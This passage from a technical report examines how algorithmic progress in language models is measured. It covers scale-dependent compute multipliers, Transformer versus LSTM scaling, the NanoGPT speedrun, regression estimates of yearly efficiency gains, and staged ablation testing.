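When two improvements are combined, the second gain must be measured at the smaller budget left after the first saving. Suppose the first change reduces the compute needed to match a 10²² FLOP run by 100x, and the second saves 8x at 10²² FLOP, 4x at 10²¹ and 2x at 10²⁰. After the first change, 10²⁰ FLOP is enough to match the original run, and at that budget the second change saves only 2x. The combined gain is therefore 200x, while multiplying the two values for 10²² FLOP would give 800x. The two changes don't overlap or clash, and both measurements are accurate, so the 800x figure is wrong only because it uses the second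 gain at the wrong budget. It would be correct if the second change saved 8x at every budget, however much the first gain varied.

### Transformers against LSTMs

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million on text from C4. They used 40 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. They took the lowest loss any model reached at each amount of compute, subtracted the irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs.

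To give the LSTM a fair chance, the researchers started from a strong recipe published in 2017 and turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training to discourage memorisation. This lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than one-layer versions at every size.

The Transformer's 7.9x advantage at a loss of 5.3 rose to 29x at a stricter threshold. The first version of the paper gave 6.3x and 26x, and set the stricter threshold at a loss of 4.4. In both versions, the advantage grew roughly fourfold within the range of the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, which found that Transformers had a steeper curve than LSTMs in models of speech sounds.

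Most other changes had little effect on the slope. The Retro Transformer, with its four older components, had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. Transformers trained with stochastic gradient descent scaled much like those trained with AdamW. An earlier study by Hestness and colleagues also found no difference in exponent between Adam and stochastic gradient descent, or between LSTMs and another recurrent design.

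Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the changes made to the Transformer since 2017 as scale-invariant. That is reasonable over the range they tested, but the effect of a small difference in slope grows with compute. If the difference between the slopes of 0.089 and 0.093 is real, the modern version's advantage grows by 1.11x for each tenfold increase in compute, and nearly doubles between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP.

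### Correcting the division between size and data

A multiplier can also depend on scale when the network and its loss formula stay the same. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues assumed Hoffmann's loss formula was correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule.

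At 10²³ FLOP, the older rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. The best division under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. It lowers the reducible loss from 0.43 to 0.32, which is equivalent to 7.3x compute. The formula gives these multipliers at other budgets:

| Budget under the older rule (FLOP) | Multiplier from correcting the division |
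|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6x |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0x |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2x |
| 10²² | 3.4x |
| 10²³ | 7.3x |
| 10²⁴ | 18x |

The two rules give almost the same model near 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a team that compared them at that budget would have found no gain. At larger budgets, the older rule gives the model too little training text, and the wasted compute grows with the budget. The exponents α and β in the loss formula are the same at every budget.

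Ho and colleagues had judged the new rule equivalent to 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress, or 2x to 4x at their estimated rate of one doubling every 8 months. That agrees fairly well with the 3.7x that Gundlach and colleagues calculate for 2023 budgets. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the change as correcting a single mistake. On that view, the correction cannot be repeated, though it saves more compute as budgets grow.

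### An account of progress from 2012 to 2023

To turn these curves into a history, Gundlach and colleagues needed a typical frontier budget for each year. They used Epoch AI's trend for notable models, in which training compute grows 4.2x a year and reaches about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2025. Their breakdown for 2012 to 2023 is:

| Change | Multiplier at the 2023 budget |
|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer scaled by Kaplan and colleagues' rule | 352x |
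| Kaplan and colleagues' rule to Hoffmann and colleagues' | 3.7x |
| Everything else they include | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

Most of the 2.6x is the 2x that Gundlach and colleagues assume for mixture of experts. The later changes to the Transformer add only about 1.3x, because the researchers scaled them down to match the joint test. The first two rows account for 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

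If this account is right, most of the measured gain came from using two old ideas at larger compute budgets. Ho and colleagues gave a single multiplier of 7.2x for the Transformer, which is close to the 7.9x that Gundlach and colleagues measured in tiny models but about 50 times smaller than their 352x. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 article from the research organisation Forethought, uses the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to show how much the gain depends on compute. In that version, the total gain reached 21,400x by 2025, but the same changes would have given only 155x with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. This difference matters for any forecast of a compute slowdown.

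### How reliable the extrapolation is

The largest runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 frontier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls extrapolating this way heroic and notes that the degree of scale dependence might itself change with scale. The LSTM's curve has to be extrapolated even further, because an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 10²² FLOP. That is about eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained. Nobody would have used that much compute on a one-layer LSTM without redesigning it first, so the 352x figure compares the Transformer with a model that would probably never have existed.

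Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their total depends on the gap between the two exponents by making the gap 25 per cent smaller and 25 per cent larger. When they held the fitted losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they changed only the exponents, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million. The second range is too wide, because changing only the exponents also changes the losses in the region where they had measurements. Varying the assumed floor between 1.6 and 2.2 affected the total much less. In all the tests, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the progress.

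The published exponents are also too heavily rounded to reproduce the totals. If frontier compute grew 4.2x a year to reach 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2025, it was about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP in 2023. At that budget, the published coefficients and exponents put the modern Transformer about 3,400x ahead of the LSTM, but the total of 3,360x implies only about 1,700x after removing the assumed 2x for mixture of experts. With the coefficients fixed, shifting each exponent by up to 0.0005, which is within rounding, gives anything from 1,500x to 7,800x. For further work with these figures, refitting the curves from the released code is therefore safer than using the printed constants.

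The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, because the growth appears within the measured range. They are much weaker evidence for the size of that advantage in 2023, which could easily be ten times smaller or larger than the central estimate. The paper's two versions are a mild example of this uncertainty, since they give different totals for 2012 to 2023. The total in the first version was 6,930x.

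### Progress relative to what?

When multipliers depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers in which the algorithm stays the same and only the compute increases each year. The Transformers' compute multiplier grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, because more compute keeps widening the gap, but it stays at the assumed 2x when measured against dense Transformers.

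The figure of 63 per cent a year measures how much faster the compute needed by an LSTM would have to grow to keep up, but a forecaster could mistake it for a steady supply of discoveries. A developer who already has a Transformer can't get that gain again, so the useful reference for them is the method in use today.

The choice of reference also changes how large a real improvement appears. Suppose a change makes every Transformer 2x more efficient at all budgets, so that an improved Transformer with budget C matches an ordinary one with budget 2C. On the fitted curves, an LSTM needs 2^1.39, or 2.6, times as much compute to match an ordinary Transformer with budget 2C as to match one with budget C. The change is therefore a 2x gain measured against Transformers and a 2.6x gain measured against LSTMs. Two studies that use different references could disagree about how much progress it represents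 even if both measure it perfectly.

### Gains that shrink with scale

If the new method has the smaller exponent, the power of C in the formula is negative and the multiplier falls as budgets grow. A slight difference in exponents matters over a large range of budgets. Suppose a change is worth 2x at 10¹⁸ FLOP but lowers the exponent from 0.093 to 0.090. By 10²⁴ FLOP it is worth only about 1.26x. A difference of 0.003 would be hard to measure in a small experiment, especially one that tested only one or two budgets.

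Some published gains seem to shrink with scale. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the speed-ups from new optimisers fell as models grew. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited by Forethought, claims that filtering helps at small budgets but loses its value as compute grows, until a developer does best with no filtering. That would support Patel and Han's suspicion that large models can learn from mediocre pages. But data selection can also become more valuable with scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sorscher and colleagues, which found that loss can fall faster than any power law when researchers choose well which examples to remove.

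Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Epoch AI also suggests that reasoning training, which became very important for later models, would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. A team that ranks ideas by a single small-scale test can therefore keep some whose benefits shrink with scale and reject others that would have become useful.

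### Mixture of experts since 2023

The 2x gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed for mixture of experts comes from comparisons that held the number of experts fixed. Newer evidence suggests the gain is larger and grows with compute. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at Ant Group to measure this gain. To compare well-trained models, they first worked out how the best step size, batch size and split between model size and data change with the compute budget. They then varied the activation ratio, the share of experts that process each token.

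At every budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a lower activation ratio gave a lower loss for the same computation per token, and the lowest ratio tested, 0.8 per cent, gave the best results. The multiplier over dense models also grew with the budget. The fitted formula predicts a multiplier of more than 7x at 10²² FLOP for a model with a 3.1 per cent activation ratio. With the logarithm bases that best reproduce that prediction, the multiplier grows by a factor of about 1.26 for each tenfold increase in compute, much more slowly than the Transformer's multiplier over the LSTM.

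To check the prediction, Tian and colleagues trained two models on the same 1 trillion tokens: a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, about 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. The mixture of experts reached a slightly lower training loss and did slightly better on benchmarks, with about a seventh of the compute. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the dense model's size and token count are close to the best for its budget, so fixing the number of tokens shouldn't have put it at much of a disadvantage. The comparison is good evidence for a gain of about 7x at this scale, but it doesn't directly confirm the growth rate, because it covers only one budget.

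Other studies differ on both the size and the direction of the trend. Forethought reads a gain of 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP from *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024). At the same budget, Tian and colleagues' formula gives about 4.6x for the model above. The 2024 paper also describes a 2022 study which concluded that mixture of experts is more efficient only up to a certain model size. But that study trained every model on the same amount of text, so its larger models may have had too little data.

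Adding experts may also bring diminishing returns. *Toward Inference-optimal Mixture-of-Expert Large Language Models* (2024) found that the benefit of more experts stayed the same across different numbers of training tokens, but shrank as the number of experts rose from 16 to 32. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), finds conditions under which more experts mainly change the constants in the scaling law rather than the exponents. Studies may disagree partly because they hold different things fixed. A developer who adds experts as the budget grows will see a different trend from one who keeps a single design.

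Tian and colleagues' result would replace the assumed 2x gain with 7x, raising the total for 2012 to 2023 from about 3,360x to about 11,800x, although Gundlach and colleagues consider the better ways of increasing the number of experts to fall outside their period. It would also mean that modern Transformers make some progress against dense ones without any new invention. If the gain rises by 1.26x for every tenfold increase in compute, and compute budgets grow 4.2x a year, the gain grows by about 16 per cent a year instead of staying flat.

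## Measuring the total and dividing it among the parts

Researchers have measured the overall rate of progress in two ways. Some follow a public contest that documents every improvement to one small model. Others fit a formula to results from hundreds of published models to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Contest results suggest that better methods cut the FLOP needed to reach the same performance by about 1.6x a year, while central estimates from published models range from about 3x to 20x a year.

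### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model as fast as they can on eight H100 GPUs. The model trains on text from FineWeb and must reach a loss of 3.28 on text kept out of training. It can use at most about 124 million parameters per token, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The contest started from a program by Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes to reach that loss.

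According to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 (AI agents share the credit for four). The last record took 1.43 minutes, a speed-up of 31x. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the time fell to 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed there until July, and then dropped to 2 minutes 20 seconds. By May 2026 it was 81.2 seconds, and in June a social-media post relayed by the link site Backlist (2026) claimed 77.34 seconds, which would bring the total speed-up to 35x.

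Most of the gains are small. If 76 improvements multiply to 31x, the average one contributes less than 1.05x. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three students set the 81.2-second record. An attention head's output for a token includes part of that token's own value, which the network already has in its residual stream. The students subtracted a share of this part, learned separately for each head. This lowered the loss enough for them to drop 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps. On their development machine, dropping the steps alone saved 1.64 seconds but left the loss at 3.283, just above the target. Adding the subtraction brought the loss down to 3.279 and reduced the saving to 0.55 seconds, or 0.7 per cent. They ran each version ten times because the loss varied by about 0.0014 between repeat runs.

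In a later note, METR (2026) estimated that a 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly 2,500 dollars of human labour, based on interviews with two prolific contributors and a language model's judgement of recent entries. At that rate, halving the training time would cost about 175,000 dollars in labour. The average gain per record and the effort behind it seem to have changed little since January 2025.

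The gains from successive records always multiply to the total, even if the improvements overlap heavily, because contestants measure each improvement with all the earlier ones in place. The contest therefore gives a reliable total, but the credit for each improvement depends on when contestants added it.

### What the records consist of

METR used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to classify the records. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a 6.7x speed-up, adaptations of existing work 3.0x, and new inventions 1.6x. The inventions include Muon, which a contestant introduced in the third record. METR also found that fairly shallow or moderately difficult ideas produced a speed-up of about 21x, out of 31x in total. For example, moving to a new library called FlexAttention gave a 30 per cent speed-up.

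Hans Gundlach, first author of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, analysed the contest separately in 2026. He also had Claude sort the records into categories, and found that architecture contributed the most. His architecture category covers activations, shortcuts between layers and similar changes. The classification is rough because Claude had to assign one category to each record, even those that combined several changes, and Gundlach only spot-checked the results.

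He then had Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding system, estimate the FLOP behind each record. The estimates fell almost as fast as the training time, which leaves only about a 1.1x speedup for better kernels, number formats and other changes that save time without saving FLOP. Karpathy's starting program already used FlashAttention and fused kernels, so contestants had less to gain from better kernels.

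The 1.1x must be a net figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions that upgrading PyTorch, the software library the contestants use, made training 9 per cent faster in 2024. That upgrade alone accounts for nearly all of the 1.1x, yet other records came from faster kernels and better communication between chips. Either some of the changes that saved FLOP also lowered utilisation, or the FLOP estimates are slightly wrong.

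### Converting the speed-up into a yearly rate

The 31x gain works out to about 6.5x a year over the contest's 22 months. Gundlach instead spreads it over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, because the starting program closely followed GPT-2's design, and gets a gain in FLOP efficiency of 1.61x a year. Seven years is the more sensible period, since the first 20 records mostly applied or adapted existing research. METR reports that a separate analysis by Parker Whitfill gives a similar rate for FLOP efficiency.

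The rate also agrees with the 1.58x a year that Gundlach's earlier experiments imply for training runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOP between 2012 and 2023, a match he calls suspiciously close. The agreement is much worse for 2019 to 2023, the years that both analyses cover, when the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85x and the speedrun rate implies 6.77x. Gundlach suspects that his experiments missed some innovations and that contestants have tuned their entries too closely to this one task.

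Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that he doesn't expect some of the record-setting changes to scale to larger models. The contest can also reject ideas that would help larger models. djdumpling's team tried several new optimisers whose very slow running averages need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, but a whole run lasts only about 1,450. Other ideas made each step faster but required recompiling kernels partway through, which took more time than the faster steps saved. In a run lasting weeks, the recompiling time would hardly matter. Still, Gundlach found that the gains were only slightly larger in a model with 124 million parameters than in one with 1.5 billion.

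### The falling cost of GPT-2

The cost of training a model to match the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5x a year, according to a calculation by Karpathy quoted in Willison (2026). OpenAI trained the original on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for 168 hours, at 8 dollars an hour each, for about 43,000 dollars. In January 2026, Karpathy's program nanochat trained a model with a higher CORE score on eight H100s in 3.04 hours, for about 73 dollars. Many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speedrun.

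In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests one way to divide the 600x. He presents it as a guess to show that the total is plausible, and says he did not check it in detail. Gundlach made a similar split for an earlier replication by Karpathy, which cost $672 in 2024.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes, for the 73-dollar run | Gundlach, for the 672-dollar run |
|---|---|---|
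| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 10x |
| Better learning algorithm | 5x | not included |
| Better data and better use of it | 8x | 3x |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5x | about 2.25x |
| Product | 600x | about 68x |

Gundlach calculated the last factor by dividing the total saving by the other two, so any error in those two also affects it. His 10x for hardware is probably much too high, because it assumes that an H100 has a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, which it reaches only with 8-bit numbers or with matrices that contain a special pattern of zeros. With the ordinary 16-bit peak of 989 trillion, the hardware gain is about 5.5x, close to Byrnes's 6x, and the last factor rises to around 4x.

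The nanochat run gives a rough check on Byrnes's split. Documentation hosted by Mintlify puts the run's training compute at 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI never published how many times GPT-2 went through its training text. Karpathy puts its total training tokens at 100 billion, or about ten passes, while an estimate in Epoch AI's database gives an average of about 20. With those two figures, the 600x divides as follows.

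| Source of the saving | 100 billion tokens | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer FLOP | 21x | 44x |
| Lower price per peak 16-bit FLOP | 6.3x | 6.3x |
| Higher utilisation, including the use of 8-bit numbers | 4.5x | 2.1x |

The number of passes GPT-2 made over its training data is unknown. If it made 20, the saving in FLOP is close to 40x, the product of Byrnes's factors for the learning algorithm and data. If it made only ten, his split overstates the gain from methods that save FLOP by about a factor of two and understates the gain from better use of the chips by the same factor.

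Dividing the saving in FLOP between data and algorithms is harder still. Gundlach notes that Karpathy matched GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, the test of common sense, with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu instead of about 100 billion. Matching the smallest GPT-2 took fewer than 10 billion, a gain of around 10x. Part of the gain comes from having more text to draw on, because OpenAI repeated its text many times and Karpathy did not. Gundlach suspects that higher quality alone is worth 2x to 4x. He gets a total of about 300x in seven years, or 2.2x a year, if he combines the full 10x for data with the speedrun's gain.

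METR compares two larger totals that measure different things, Whitfill's 707x speed-up and Gundlach's cost reduction of about 75x. The 75x appears to be the fall from about $50,000 to $672, so it includes cheaper chips and stops in 2024. Whitfill's 707x is measured on fixed hardware and counts the move to 16-bit numbers as a software gain. If FLOP efficiency improved 1.7x a year, it would explain only about 40x of this, leaving about 17x for faster processing. Gundlach's much smaller remainder excludes most of the gain from faster processing because he compares chips by peak rates that already assume low-precision arithmetic.

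### Fitting a formula to published models

Measuring progress across models of many sizes requires a different method. A simple version picks a level of performance, finds the models that reached it, and measures how quickly their training compute fell over time. With few models at each level, the results can be absurd. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 performed similarly to Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would multiply efficiency by more than 200 million in a year.

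The estimated pace of progress also depends on the performance level chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that in computer vision, a different benchmark or threshold could change the estimate about tenfold. An easy threshold makes better algorithms look less important because old methods can reach it with a little more compute, whereas they might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one.

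Ho and colleagues avoided choosing a level by fitting one formula to all their models at once. As Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, explains, this kind of fit effectively averages over levels of performance, but it needs a lot of data and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make effective parameters and effective tokens grow at constant rates:

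N′ = N × e^(gt)

D′ = D × e^(ht)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the growth rates. Putting N′ and D′ into Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, without the floor, gives

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−αgt) + (B/D^β) × e^(−βht)

Comparing models of different sizes determines α and β, and comparing models from different dates determines the products αg and βh. Dividing these products by α and β gives the growth rates g and h. Effective compute then doubles every ln 2/(g + h) years.

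The researchers had enough information on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, each tested on Wikipedia text or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The ten best versions together gave 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6. Halving every 8 months means that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year.

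Versions that let the scaling exponents change over time predicted the left-out models about as well as versions that kept them fixed, so the data can't show whether multipliers stayed constant or grew with scale. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the formula also gives a 22,000-fold improvement from better methods, but no comparison within the dataset shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, accounting for 58 per cent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also applied Shapley attribution to the fall in predicted perplexity. They credit 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to larger models and more text, and 5 to 40 per cent to better methods, depending on which models they compare. Better methods account for 41 per cent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 7 per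 cent of the improvement from an early Transformer to OpenAI's much larger GPT-3. Training compute grew far more over the second comparison, so it gets more of the credit even if methods improved just as quickly.

Most of the estimated gain from better methods came from better use of data, and little from better use of parameters. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI newsletter post, considers this weak evidence that data drives progress. Small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to better use of parameters, but they changed the estimated total much less.

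### Whitfill's objection

The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the result. Suppose, for simplicity, that only the amount of text limits the loss. Then

ln L = ln B − β ln D − βht − βε

where ε measures how far a developer's methods are ahead of the average for that year. Ho and colleagues have no data on ε, so their fit leaves it out. If developers with better methods also train on more text, the fit credits the text with some of what the methods achieved. This makes β too high and the growth rate h too low. If developers with better methods use less text, the errors are reversed.

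Whitfill thinks the correlation between algorithm quality and corpus size could be positive or negative. A company with strong engineers may have both better algorithms and a larger corpus, but a company that is already ahead has less reason to collect more text. In simulations using the sizes and dates of Ho and colleagues' datasets, a true rate of 45 per cent a year appeared as 16.5 per cent when the correlation was 0.5, and as 93 per cent when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns that these figures depend on how much the quality of methods varies between developers, which he had to assume.

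He also roughly estimates the actual bias. Controlled experiments, in which every model uses the same methods, give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Since the growth rate is calculated by dividing by β, their estimate of progress might be about nine times too high.

This correction is probably too large. A growth rate nine times lower would mean that compute requirements halve every six years, a gain of only 1.12x a year. The speedrun shows faster progress than that, even with the text held fixed. The two values of β also come from different kinds of fit. The fits to the controlled experiments include a floor. Ho and colleagues' main fits leave it out, which makes all of the exponents in those fits smaller. This lowers both β and the product βh, so much of the effect cancels when one is divided by the other, and Ho and colleagues found that leaving out the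 floor hardly changed their halving time. Whitfill stresses that the two values could differ for many other reasons. His general objection is still sound, because developers choose their budgets partly based on how good their methods are.

### Four factors in 809 models

One way to reduce this bias is to estimate each developer's efficiency separately. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and converted each score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Their formula is

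log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term represents progress that all developers share, the developer term a company's own techniques and data, and the remainder is specific to each model. Dividing a term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a compute multiplier. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, for a multiplier of 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5x. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the average rate is about 3.5x a year.

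That rate is uncertain. The period term had already reached 0.70 in the middle period, so the regression shows no shared progress after early 2024. The rate also depends on the sample. Applying the same conversion to the published coefficients for 122 models from major developers gives 2.2x instead of 7.5x. Splitting those models by training compute gives 1.7x for the lower-compute half and 51x for the higher-compute half.

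Differences between developers are larger than the shared gain. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much from its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th. Whitfill's objection still applies to the study with variation this large, because a developer may decide how much compute to give a model after seeing how well its methods work.

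Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last. In log-odds, the extra compute added 2.9, shared progress added 0.7 and developer effects added 0.3, while the remainder subtracted 1.3, for a total gain of 2.5. The negative remainder means GPT-4.5 was about 44 times less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's.

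A simpler explanation is that the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is too high. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, and the researchers used an outside estimate that they describe as very uncertain. If the true figure were a tenth of that estimate, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 and the remainder would shrink to −0.5. Compute would still be the largest factor, as it was when they repeated the analysis without such estimates.

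Better methods matter more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15 per cent, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold. The last model in that comparison is Minitron 4B, which NVIDIA made by pruning and distilling a larger model. The 50-fold figure therefore excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

### Why the yearly rates differ

Epoch AI's survey also lists three studies from 2025 that mostly cover pretraining but include some gains from post-training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated 3x a year. A second study by Ho and colleagues found 6x with its main method, 20x with a simpler regression and 10x by comparing models directly. Scher's median estimate was 16x. The brackets in the table show each estimate's uncertainty range, where there is one.

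| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, speedrun | FLOP to reach a fixed loss, same text | 1.6x |
| Gundlach, with data added | The same, with a rough 10x for data | 2.2x |
| Karpathy, nanochat | Dollars to match GPT-2, including cheaper chips | 2.5x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute to reach a fixed loss | 3x (1.5x to 64x) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3x (2x to 40x) |
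| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro | about 3.5x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6x (2x to 50x) |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20x, overall guess (2x to 200x) |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10x, best guess (2x to 50x) |

The range for Ho and colleagues' 2024 study is wider than in their paper because it comes from a later calculation with updated data. Anson Ho's figure of 10x a year is a personal judgement, not the result of a new fit. He bases his case for fast progress partly on the fact that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU than GPT-3 did with the same training compute, which implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year. But he also points out that at 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's from six years earlier, though the two designs don't look that different.

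Data and scale can account for much of the gap between the speedrun and the 3x estimates. In the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, the average gain was 1.58x a year at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 2.23x at 10²³, because the Transformer and the corrected balance between model size and training text help more in larger runs. A 10x gain from data over seven years is equivalent to 1.39x a year. Multiplying 2.23 by 1.39 gives 3.1x, close to Ho and colleagues' 2.8x. The match may be a coincidence, since the calculation combines different periods and assumes that data gains measured on small models hold at a much larger scale. It also assumes that gains from data and algorithms multiply, but Patel and Han found a joint gain only about a third as large as the product of the separate gains.

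Post-training has a larger effect on recent estimates than on long-run ones. If reasoning training gave a single gain of 10x, it would multiply the annual rate by 3.2 in an estimate that covers two years, but by only 1.26 in one that covers ten. A high rate measured over a short period may therefore include a jump that developers can't repeat every two years. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models from their main analysis because they had no data on the compute those models use to answer questions, so their rate leaves out this source of progress.

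Distillation raises estimates of progress that track the smallest model at each level of performance, such as the 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found. It does not raise estimates from the speedrun, because contestants start from raw text and the clock covers the whole training run.

The estimate also depends on the test. When Mertens and colleagues replaced MMLU-Pro with difficult mathematics problems, their estimate of shared progress rose from 7.5x to 11x. They suggest that some developers may have deliberately targeted mathematics. Such targeting would do little to improve the prediction of Wikipedia articles, the main test in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study.

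## Which parts can be worked on in parallel

In the NanoGPT speedrun, many contestants work at once, but each new record has to build on the last. AI companies face a similar constraint. Many teams can test ideas at the same time, but the ideas that pass must all work together in one large training run.

### From an idea to the main run

An idea usually goes through four steps:

1. A team tests it in a small model against a well-tuned baseline.
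2. If it helps, the team repeats the test at several larger sizes.
3. The developer combines the ideas that passed and tests them together.
4. The combined recipe goes into the main run.

Separate teams can do the first two steps at the same time, as long as they share a baseline and a set of tests. The joint test has to wait for their results, and the main run has to wait for the joint test.

*The Smol Training Playbook* documents this process for SmolLM3, a 2025 language model with 3 billion parameters. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, wrote the playbook and trained the model on 11 trillion tokens. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), most of the ablations trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, one such test takes 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/730 of the compute for the final run. One test compared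 ordinary attention with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share a set of keys and values. The two performed equally well, and the developers chose the grouped version because it needs less memory. They ruled out mixture of experts because the model had to fit on users' own devices.

Testing ideas in stages saves a lot of compute. Suppose a company tests 100 ideas at 10¹⁹ FLOP each, the best 20 at 10²⁰ and the best four at 10²¹, then combines those four in one run of 10²² FLOP. The total is 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, while testing all 100 ideas at 10²² would take 59 times as much. Saving compute is the only reason to run the smaller tests first. A company in a hurry could test every idea at all three sizes at once, but the individual tests would then take about 16 times as much compute.

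In *Compute Multipliers*, James Betker argues that almost every machine-learning researcher should test ideas against a baseline that uses the same compute. A new architecture should beat a Transformer given equal compute, and a new dataset should beat the old one in an otherwise identical model trained for just as long. Almost any method can set a record, he says, if its inventors use enough compute and choose an evaluation that suits it. He expects most published ideas to fail a fair comparison. Those that pass can be valuable even if the gain is small. For a company with 4,000 chips that cost 25,000 dollars each, a 5 per cent gain is worth about 5 million dollars of hardware.

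Hugging Face also warns that promising results from small ablations sometimes fail to hold at scale, which supports Betker's case for testing at several sizes. But he requires a gain to appear at every size, which would rule out methods that help only in larger runs, as the Transformer does on Gundlach and colleagues' curves. A developer can avoid rejecting such methods by checking how the gain changes with size.

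For the joint test, Hugging Face recommends changing one thing at a time, then combining the successful changes and checking them again. Each result is easy to interpret, but this method uses runs inefficiently. With five changes, running the baseline and each change twice takes 12 runs, and the error in each estimated effect is as large as the usual variation between repeat runs. A balanced set of 16 combinations, like Sengupta's, halves that error because every run helps estimate the effects of all five changes. It also gives some evidence of how the changes interact. A developer with enough chips can start all 16 runs on the same day.

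### Dependencies between pairs of parts

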